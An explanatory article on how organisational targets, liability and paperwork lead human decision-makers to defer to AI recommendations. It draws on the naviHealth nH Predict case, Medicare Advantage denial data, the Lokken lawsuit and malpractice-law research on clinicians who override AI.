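# Institutional capture by AI recommendations: when people keep the authority to decide but can rarely depart from the AI

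## How the right to decide can separate from control over the decision

Banks, insurers, hospitals and government offices use AI systems, or simpler statistical scores, to recommend how employees should decide people's applications, claims or cases. The law or the organisation's own rules usually leave the decision to the employee. Institutional capture by AI recommendations occurs when an organisation's rules and incentives confine its decision-makers to options an AI system endorses, even though they keep the right to choose otherwise. It differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the agency that regulates it. Some writers on AI risk see this pattern as one route to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation.

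A loan officer at a hypothetical bank opens an application and sees that the scoring system recommends refusing it. She knows the applicant's trade, thinks the low score reflects an ordinary seasonal dip in income, and has the right to approve the loan. To do that, she must write a memo, wait two days for a supervisor to countersign it, and answer for the loss if the borrower defaults. Accepting the recommendation takes one click, and nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid. She has eleven more files to close before five o'clock, so she refuses the loan.

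### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a paper about bosses and their subordinates, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions, whoever holds the right. In their example, a company's shareholders have little control over the board, and the executives who may dominate that board often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose. The loan officer has formal authority over the application, but real authority lies mostly with the scoring system and the managers who wrote the rules around it.

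Aghion and Tirole also modelled how the right to decide can separate from control over the decision. A boss and a subordinate each try to learn what a set of possible projects is worth, and they succeed with probabilities E and e respectively. The boss picks her own favourite if she succeeds. Otherwise she approves any proposal the subordinate makes, because his favourite is worth something to her on average and a project chosen blindly could be a disaster. The subordinate's proposal therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − E)e. If a scoring system replaces the subordinate and always produces a recommendation (e = 1), while the officer in the boss's role has time to study one file in five (E = 0.2), the system determines the outcome of 80% of the files. Overload and urgency raise that share by lowering E.

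In the 1997 model, the boss defers because she lacks information and deferring is her best choice, not because anyone threatens her. The model covers only part of the subject, because the loan officer defers despite having the information.

An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that people override. Nominal oversight means that a person approves AI outputs but has little practical ability to change them. Under meaningful human control, a person can understand, question and change the outcome, and does so when there is reason to. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses a similar standard, under which oversight is meaningful if the person's involvement improves the decisions. A low override rate alone does not show which arrangement an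 office has, because alert reviewers would also rarely override a very accurate system.

### Three reasons for following a system

People follow recommendations because they believe them, because they do not check them, or because disagreeing would cost them something.

Reviewers often have good reason to believe an AI's recommendation, but some show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS briefing describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI-generated rating beside each. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Other reviewers have no view about the recommendation because they haven't looked at the file, perhaps since the last two hundred recommendations were fine. Still others look at the file and disagree with the recommendation,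 but sign anyway. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system for fear of the consequences, especially if the system later turns out to have been right.

Fear of being penalized for disagreeing with an AI is institutional, unlike trusting it too much or forgetting to check it. A person working alone, with no employer, can make either of those mistakes, but she would fear a penalty only if somebody could impose one, such as a manager, a court or a licensing board.

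In a real office, these reasons can be hard to separate, and the institution itself can also lead employees not to check. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without proper review, under internal policies and targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Management had set a pace of work that would have made these employees look careless to an observer.

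Training can correct misplaced belief in the AI and teach people to check its recommendations. It does little about an officer's fear of overriding the AI, because it doesn't change what happens to her afterwards. A better-trained officer may spot more of the bad refusals and still sign them all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats competence and authority as separate conditions of oversight. Competence comes from training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong. Authority requires that overriding the system not harm an officer's career when the employer measures throughput.

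Some indirect evidence also suggests that staff respond to what they think the organisation wants. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, and the EDPS reports that participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or left them implicit. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. The experiments did not isolate fear of punishment, so loyalty or habit could explain the results as well as deterrence could.

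Institutions have several ways of making disagreement expensive:

- Targets do it when a manager counts how many cases an employee closes, or how closely her decisions track the system's output.
- Liability does it when a court might treat the recommendation as evidence of the standard of care, the level of skill and caution against which it judges a professional.
- A licensing board can end a whole career, so a professional who expects the board to side with the system risks more than one job.
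- Paperwork tilts the choice if agreement takes a click and disagreement takes a memo.
- Under a time limit, every hour spent on an override comes out of the other cases in the queue.
- Software can leave an option off the screen, which is a form of agenda control (power over which options reach the decision-maker, and in what order), and Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that institutional AI systems shape which futures look realistic before anyone makes a final decision.
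- Lost skill raises the price slowly, as people who have leaned on recommendations for years find that they can no longer do the assessment unaided.

### The override threshold

A short calculation shows how these burdens affect an officer who is trying to act sensibly. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the system is wrong. Let F be the harm to her from following a wrong recommendation, O the harm to her from overriding a right one, and k the effort of overriding, which is the same whether or not the system is wrong.

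If she follows the system, her expected cost is pF. If she overrides, it is (1 − p)O + k. Overriding pays when

pF > (1 − p)O + k,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (O + k)/(O + F).

The right-hand side is the override threshold, meaning how sure a person must be that the system is wrong for an override to be worth the personal consequences.

If both mistakes are equally bad for the officer and overriding takes no effort, then O = F = 1 and k = 0. The threshold is 0.5, so she overrides whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override is instead three times as bad for her as a mistaken agreement, and overriding requires some paperwork, then O = 3, F = 1 and, say, k = 0.2. The threshold rises to 3.2/4, or 0.8, so an officer who is 70% sure that the system is wrong will still follow it. If k is at least as large as F, the threshold is 1 or more,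 and she gains nothing by overriding even when she is certain that the system is wrong.

The formula counts only what the officer herself stands to lose. A refused applicant's loss counts only if someone holds her accountable for it, and an applicant who was refused a loan can seldom prove he would have repaid it. In many offices F is therefore close to zero, and at F = 0 the threshold is at least 1 even without paperwork. This result depends on the imbalance between the penalties, not on their harshness alone. With O = F = 10 and k = 0.2, the threshold is 0.51, because the officer has as much to fear from a bad agreement as from a bad override. The imbalance can also favor overriding. With O = 1, F = 3 and k = 0, she would override at 25% confidence, and would often be wrong.

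Each institutional pressure affects a particular term. Targets, liability and licensing mostly raise O, or lower F by protecting people who agree with the AI. Paperwork and time limits raise k, and when the screen doesn't offer an option, k is prohibitively high unless there is some way around the software. Lost skill affects p, since someone who has not assessed an applicant unaided for years will rarely feel 80% sure of their own judgement.

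The formula is a simplification that treats people as if they put a number on their doubts and cared only about themselves. Many officials care about getting the case right, so F should include the guilt they would feel about following a wrong recommendation, which lowers the threshold. Some people will resist the pressure the formula describes.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derived a close relative of it. In their model a correct decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and working the problem out for oneself costs effort λ. A rational person then accepts the AI's answer whenever

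P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − λ/(γ + β).

With γ = β = 1 and λ = 0.2, someone who would be right 75% of the time does best by deferring to a system that is right 66% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, their rule is the override threshold with O and F equal, so effort alone can distort the decision. They conclude that the incentives need to change, because the distortion would remain even if people were perfectly rational and fully informed.

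They tested this on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs and could see an AI system's suggestion and confidence level for each. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a flat 3-pence bonus for getting the answer right without taking the suggestion. The third earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus that applied only when the system's confidence was low. Participants without a bonus took the system's answer on about 50% of the images. The flat bonus cut that to 13%, and the low-confidence bonus cut it to 20%.

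Accuracy changed much less, from 64.3% without a bonus to 63.2% with the flat one and 65.3% with the targeted one. But on images where people tend to do better than the system, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. Both bonuses also led people to ignore the system where it was more accurate than they were. Participants gamed the flat bonus by choosing to solve the image themselves and then entering the system's answer. Holstein and colleagues put the rate of such matching answers at 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but participants also described copying the system's answer for the money.

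The experiment is good evidence that pay can sharply change how much people rely on the system, even when their knowledge of it stays the same. It bears only on effort, the k in the formula. Nobody in it could lose a job or a licence, so estimates of O in a working institution have to come from cases.

### Earlier accounts of the gap

Researchers had described parts of this problem under other names. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, called one version quasi-automation, in which a person serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic process. One of his examples is a border police officer who receives the names of passengers an algorithm has selected from airline booking records and social media data. The officer may in theory ignore a name, but Wagner argues that officers search the passengers anyway, in part because the force uses each search to test and adjust the algorithm.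 He also cites an estimate by Frontex, the EU border agency, that a guard has on average only 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The officer, not the software's developers, is personally liable for a mistaken search. Wagner's evidence on what officers do comes partly from conversations with people who know the practice, so it is weaker than a count of ignored alerts would be.

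His legal point does not depend on such a count. Some protections apply only to decisions that no human takes part in, so adding a person who merely rubber-stamps a decision can remove those protections. The EDPS took up the idea in 2025. It urged organisations to presume that a system is automated if its operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to build effective oversight around it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how people are blamed for failures over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs responsibility for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical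 tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers and a presidential commission stressed human error, although plant management had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

These operators overrode the machine and made things worse because their instruments misled them, so overrides are not good in themselves. The case also complicates the formula. An operator who expects to be blamed for a system's failure faces a high F, which should encourage overriding, but that helps only if the operator can tell when the system is wrong. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a related problem in organisations that let current AI systems judge evidence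 without a matching transfer of accountability. These organisations keep nominal oversight but lose the ability to scrutinise what the systems recommend. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common this is.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) made the broadest critique. Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two faults. People are mostly unable to do the oversight that the policies assign to them, and the policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools because an agency can point to its human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm. Green proposed institutional oversight in place of reliance on the individual reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human review works.

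Green's first fault mainly concerns people who cannot tell when the algorithm is wrong, and he notes that many of the overrides people do make are bad ones. The override threshold concerns people who can tell but sign off on the recommendation anyway. Making overrides easier helps a loan officer who knows her applicant, but does harm in an office where the reviewers' hunches are worse than the score. Whether it would help therefore has to be established case by case.

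In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) continue Green's argument against the phrase "human in the loop". They think suppliers and officials often use it to reassure people without evidence that the human has any effect. The phrase suits a remotely operated robot, which sends information to a controller and receives instructions back, but a system that scores loan applications receives no such instructions. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They recommend that anyone who encounters the phrase ask what difference the person makes to the decisions and whether anyone has measured it.

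## A health insurer's target for staying close to an algorithm: naviHealth

Former employees of naviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation care for US health insurers, say they risked being fired if they strayed too far from an algorithm's predictions.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Under Medicare Advantage, its private alternative, the government pays an insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers. More than 30 million people, over half of those eligible, belonged to a Medicare Advantage plan in 2023, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

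These insurers often require prior authorisation: a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. The requirement matters a great deal in post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that people need after leaving hospital. In 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy, cost about $14,650 under traditional Medicare, while 30 days of health visits at home cost about $1,907. An insurer that receives a fixed payment therefore saves money when a patient goes home sooner.

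Insurers decide whether to pay for admission to such stays and how long to keep paying. naviHealth has handled both decisions for UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, and has also worked for Humana and several regional plans. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Most of the evidence about naviHealth's algorithm concerns the length of stays, while the best statistics on denials concern admissions.

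### How a stay ends

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT described the process in four 2023 stories, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, other illnesses and living situation, and answers questions such as whether he can eat with a spoon or read a newspaper. An algorithm called nH Predict compares him with about six million earlier patients and, within minutes, predicts how many days he will stay. That prediction helps set the dates when staff review whether he still qualifies for care.

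At a review, the case manager can approve more days herself, but only a medical director, a physician at the company, can deny coverage. She refers the case to a medical director if she is unsure that the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth Group's court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), describes this process and lists about 1,500 case managers working on continuing stays and 122 medical directors. After a denial, the patient can appeal to an outside contractor, but if he stays and loses, he owes the bill.

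On paper, these rules favour the patient, since a nurse can approve a request alone but only a doctor can deny one. Former case managers said they had much less freedom. Three of them told Ross and Herman that naviHealth denied most of their requests to extend a stay. A successful appeal might add only a few days. One said a supervisor had told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review, which nearly always ended in another denial. naviHealth responded that repeated denials can be justified, for example when someone has since installed a wheelchair ramp that the patient needed at home.

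### What a 1% margin allows

Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman show that in 2022 naviHealth expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict had projected. In 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing goals that included this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal cannot be attributed to the target alone.

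STAT reported that in 2019 nH Predict projected a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. For a stay of that length, a 1% margin is about four hours and a 3% margin is about twelve hours. These targets didn't apply to Walter, because she belonged to another insurer's plan and her stay came before them. naviHealth also calculated the percentage over a group of patients, so one could stay longer if another left early.

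The margin is still tight for a group. One case manager had 27 patients on her list. If each had a predicted stay of 16.6 days, the total would be 448 days, and 1% of that is about four and a half days for all 27. LeadingAge, a nursing home association, told the Senate about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16. Covering those 16 days would take more than three times the shared allowance, unless other patients left early to offset them.

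The target would not be easy to meet even with a good algorithm. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, and individual stays vary around its predictions with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). For 27 patients whose stays vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 8 × √27, or about 42 days, which is more than nine times the allowance. The case manager would miss the target by chance about 46% of the time. Over 300 patients, she would miss it about 36% of the time.

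Luck would almost cancel out across a whole company's patients. naviHealth told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. But a company presentation also showed a group of case managers' monthly results against the target, and Lynch said her supervisors held her to it personally.

The target raised the override threshold because a case manager could be penalized for extending a stay even when she was right to do so. She could also be penalized for ending a stay too soon, because supervisors tracked how many of her patients appealed. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that she had too many appeals and asking whether she had found out why patients were filing them. Because this penalty depended on appeals rather than mistakes, a case manager could avoid it by persuading patients not to appeal.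 naviHealth said it asked about appeals to improve its services.

Managers also gave staff arguments to use. According to one training document, if a nurse at the facility thought a patient was unsafe to leave, case managers should point out that the projection came from similar patients across the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful for understanding what patients needed and objected only to how the company applied it.

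*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, by KFF Health News, reported that patients, providers and advocates in several states had noticed that coverage often ended on the predicted date. This supports the former employees' account, but neither outlet had a count of how often stays ran past the prediction, so naviHealth's override rate is unknown.

### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan, for instance by arranging home care before a patient is discharged. It also says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the prediction. UnitedHealth acknowledges that case managers use nH Predict to help set review dates, but says their clinical judgement determines the schedule.

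This reply is mostly about formal authority. Even if a physician signed every denial, the algorithm could still influence which files reached the physician and when. Internal messages from 2021 also cast doubt on how closely some physicians read the files. Staff complained that medical directors had cut off coverage for patients whom the staff had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth told STAT that it was not aware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read the whole file.

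Walter's records are harder to reconcile with the company's position. Two days before her denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate and asserted that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Walter's medical notes from that month recorded severe pain and showed that she could not dress herself or use a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This is a single case, however, and it predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth.

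### The rise in denials

The Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care hardly changed, at 7.3% in 2019 and 7.6% in 2022.

The increase was steepest for skilled nursing. UnitedHealthcare denied about 3,000 of 215,000 requests in 2019 and about 34,000 of 273,000 in 2022, which the investigators describe as the first full year that naviHealth managed these requests. The timing suggests that naviHealth contributed to the increase, but the other insurers' figures complicate that explanation.

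| Insurer | Skilled nursing denials, 2019 | Skilled nursing denials, 2022 | Inpatient rehabilitation denials, 2019 | Inpatient rehabilitation denials, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 12.6% | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 6.3% | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 48.1% |

Humana's skilled nursing denials fell slightly, even though it had been a naviHealth client since 2017. UnitedHealthcare's denials also rose sharply for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. A general effort to cut spending on post-acute care would explain this pattern at least as well as the algorithm would.

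Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote cautiously that insurers "may be pressuring human reviewers" to follow predictive tools. They relied partly on STAT's reporting, so the two sources are not independent. The staff also found that in 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee had learned about tests of a different automated model, which made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the first reviewers had missed. It is unclear from the minutes whether the model helped clinicians find that evidence or encouraged them to look less carefully for reasons to approve.

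### What successful appeals can show

The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that naviHealth handled half of these requests and denied 14%. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of all denials. Insurers overturned 95% of all appealed denials and 97% of those issued by naviHealth.

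The 97% reversal rate covers only the naviHealth denials that were appealed, and the share of all its denials that were wrong may be lower. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a determined relative or a hospital willing to do the paperwork. Out of 1,000 requests, naviHealth would deny 140. If its patients appealed at the overall rate of 18%, about 25 would appeal and 24 would win, leaving 115 denials untested. If all 115 were correct, about 17% of naviHealth's denials were wrong. If they resembled the appealed ones, the figure would be 97%. Some reversals may also reflect records that the insurer did not have the first time.

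An earlier review by the inspector general avoided this problem by sampling denied requests instead of counting appeals. It found that 13% of the prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 met Medicare's rules. The review covered all kinds of care, so it gives no error rate for naviHealth, but it shows how much a reversal rate can differ from an error rate.

The 2024 figures support HHS OIG's conclusion that some patients did not at first get approval for care they needed. They also suggest that a wrong denial often has little consequence for the insurer, since more than four in five denials went unchallenged.

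The inspector general's data show even less about nH Predict, because they concern admissions, whereas the 1% target concerned the length of stays. UnitedHealth also says that case managers stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before the period the data cover. If so, naviHealth's staff made these denials without it.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Relatives of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, in Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group. According to AIS Health's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care* (2023), they alleged that the company used an algorithm with a known error rate of 90% to override doctors. They also alleged that it counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. No court has ruled on whether these claims are true. If the 90% comes from successful appeals, the same objection applies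 to it as to the 97%.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The two remaining claims concern whether the company kept that promise, not whether particular patients deserved more care.

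In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted from it and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the case managers and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. It does not have to produce the source code or underlying data. The judge expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

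The disciplinary records could show what happened to employees who missed the target. The public evidence on this comes mainly from a few former staff. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the two sides were also disputing in August 2026 whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance.

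### Would a physician's signature have helped?

Since January 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. They may not rely on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told STAT that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care, and that a clinician must first reassess the patient. The Senate investigators objected that CMS had not explained how a company should stop the prediction from influencing that reassessment.

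In December 2024, CMS proposed further limits on insurers' use of AI and more detailed reporting. It left both out of the final rule in April 2025, as Senator Richard Blumenthal noted in a letter (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2025). In July 2026, he and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to UnitedHealthcare again to ask whether the company still barred AI from making final denials (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026).

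Some states regulate who may deny care as medically unnecessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to do so. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so these laws mainly help people with other kinds of insurance.

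The naviHealth case gives little reason to expect much from requiring physicians to sign off on denials, because the company says that physicians already made every denial. The length-of-stay target applied to case managers, who could approve more days without a physician, so the requirement would not help a case manager who was afraid to approve them.

A signature may also involve very little review. At the insurer Cigna, a system called PxDx flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the company's list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total.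 Cigna said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that nobody went without care because of it, since it reviewed claims after treatment.

CMS is trying a similar safeguard in traditional Medicare, which has rarely used prior authorisation. In June 2025 it announced WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year pilot to begin in six states in January 2026. Companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, but any denial must come from a licensed clinician. CMS planned to pay the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so a clinician who approves a doubtful request may cost her employer money.

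Requiring a physician's review can also make approval harder. Until November 2023, naviHealth did not let its frontline clinicians approve skilled nursing care for most people who already lived in nursing homes. They had to send those requests to medical directors, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth disputed that description and said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor. In June 2024, after naviHealth had relaxed the restriction, insurers and their contractors still denied 40% of nursing home residents' requests, compared with 11% of everyone else's.

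A physician's review would protect patients better if the physician had time to read the file and no reason to favour the predicted date. Even then, the review would come too late to help a case manager who wants to approve another week but has used up the margin her target allows. To help her, naviHealth would have to change how it judges her work.

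## Clinicians who disagree with AI: juries, malpractice insurers, medical boards and hospital rules

At naviHealth, case managers who departed from an algorithm had to worry about their employer. A doctor who overrides an AI may also have to answer to people outside her hospital. If the patient comes to harm, a jury may decide whether she was careless, a malpractice insurer may have to pay for her mistake, and a state medical board may discipline her or take away her licence.

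### How a malpractice claim works

A patient who sues a doctor must show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain that US and German courts share this framework, but American jurors choose between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on an independent medical expert whom the court appoints. Many claims settle before trial, and both sides then bargain with the likely verdict in mind.

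With AI, the main legal question is what counts as a breach. Courts compare the doctor's conduct with the standard of care, and a bad outcome alone does not prove a breach. Traditionally, a doctor met the standard if she did what other doctors customarily did. Some US states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, which allows a jury to find that a whole profession's custom was careless.

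A technology can move from optional to compulsory within a few decades. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) traces this change for X-rays through court cases. In 1910, a Washington court heard testimony that doctors used X-rays only as a matter of extreme care. In 1928, an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough for a negligence claim, and by 1961 the law clearly required X-rays for injuries.

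An AI diagnostic tool could become part of the standard of care, as the X-ray did, in two steps. Courts would first expect doctors to consult it, so a radiologist who never ran the software would have to explain why. Later, they might expect doctors to follow it, so a radiologist who ran the software but disagreed with it would have to explain the disagreement. Overriding the tool would look careless only after this second step. David Simon, a law professor quoted in Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026), expects AI to change the standard gradually, one subspecialty at a time, as enough doctors in each adopt it.

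### Why liability could make doctors defer

Froomkin and colleagues start by assuming a machine that diagnoses some diseases better than doctors do. Some systems already do so in tests. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a Microsoft system that reached up to 85% accuracy on a set of case studies, while experienced doctors were less than a quarter as accurate. Froomkin and colleagues expected the law to push hospitals to adopt such a machine quickly, because hospitals could send their scans to a computer elsewhere and would not need expensive equipment on site.

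Once courts treated the AI as the standard of care, a doctor who followed it would be fairly safe, unless its diagnosis was so absurd that any competent doctor would have noticed. Overriding it would be "a terrible malpractice risk", because the AI would be right more often than the doctor.

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 95% of patients and a doctor for 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among 2,000 patients, they will disagree about 370. The AI will be right about 285 of those and the doctor about 85. If she cannot tell which 85, she does best by deferring every time. If she can recognise even some of them, a legal rule that deters her from ever overriding the AI also stops her from correcting the AI's mistakes in those cases.

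Froomkin and colleagues also worried that hospitals relying on AI would need and train fewer specialists, leaving fewer people able to spot its errors. The AI also learns from the records of earlier patients. If nearly all of those records reflect its own diagnoses and treatments, a consistent error may never come to light, because no doctor will have tried anything else. They called a specialty that depends on AI in this way a "diagnostic monoculture".

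Courts can also keep relying on a technology after it proves less useful than expected. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the fetus during labour would halve deaths and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but malpractice verdicts involving the monitoring continued.

As a remedy, Froomkin and colleagues proposed making a doctor's meaningful participation part of the standard of care. They accepted that this would be expensive, since hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor. They also accepted that society's interest in keeping human judgement could conflict with a patient's interest in the best result.

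Berz, who writes about English law, doubts that courts would or should require doctors to follow an AI just because it is more accurate on average. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logically defensible. Berz argues that an AI that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than the doctor being sued, and may do worse for patients with rare conditions. She would recognise a duty to follow an AI only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance in England) has endorsed it, and the doctor can interpret its output.

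Even then, Berz would let doctors depart from the AI's advice if they gave a clinical reason. Doctors may still be under a good deal of pressure to agree with the AI, because an experienced doctor's suspicion can be sound but hard to put into words.

Other scholars predict the opposite pressure. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they argue that the law protects doctors who follow standard care, so the safest use of AI is to confirm what a doctor already planned to do. Doctors would then ignore the AI when it had something new to offer. Both predictions could be right at different times, since an AI's unusual advice may later become standard care.

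In a short comment, the US think tank Equitable Growth objected more simply that hospitals cannot take doctors out of the loop, because doctors assess afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct. It expected the real problem to come later, when software starts recommending treatments without being able to explain why. Froomkin and colleagues also thought the danger would be greater then.

### How mock jurors judge rejected advice

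Too few negligence cases have involved medical AI to show how juries judge doctors who accept or reject its advice, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults, each of whom read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. In every version, an AI recommends a dose of chemotherapy, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg, her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her.

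Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new US sample in 2023. After both teams excluded people who failed checks on their attention or understanding, the average ratings were:

| Dose the AI recommended | Dose the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 |
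|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The AI's influence is clearest when we compare rows in which the patient received the same dose. In 2020, participants rated the doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the chosen dose, whichever dose that was, but only 0.68 points higher for choosing the standard dose. In 2023, the figures were 0.42 and 0.29. The AI's recommendation still had a larger effect than the choice of dose, but its effect had shrunk by about two thirds. Attitudes may have changed in three years, or the difference may come from the new participants and slightly different wording.

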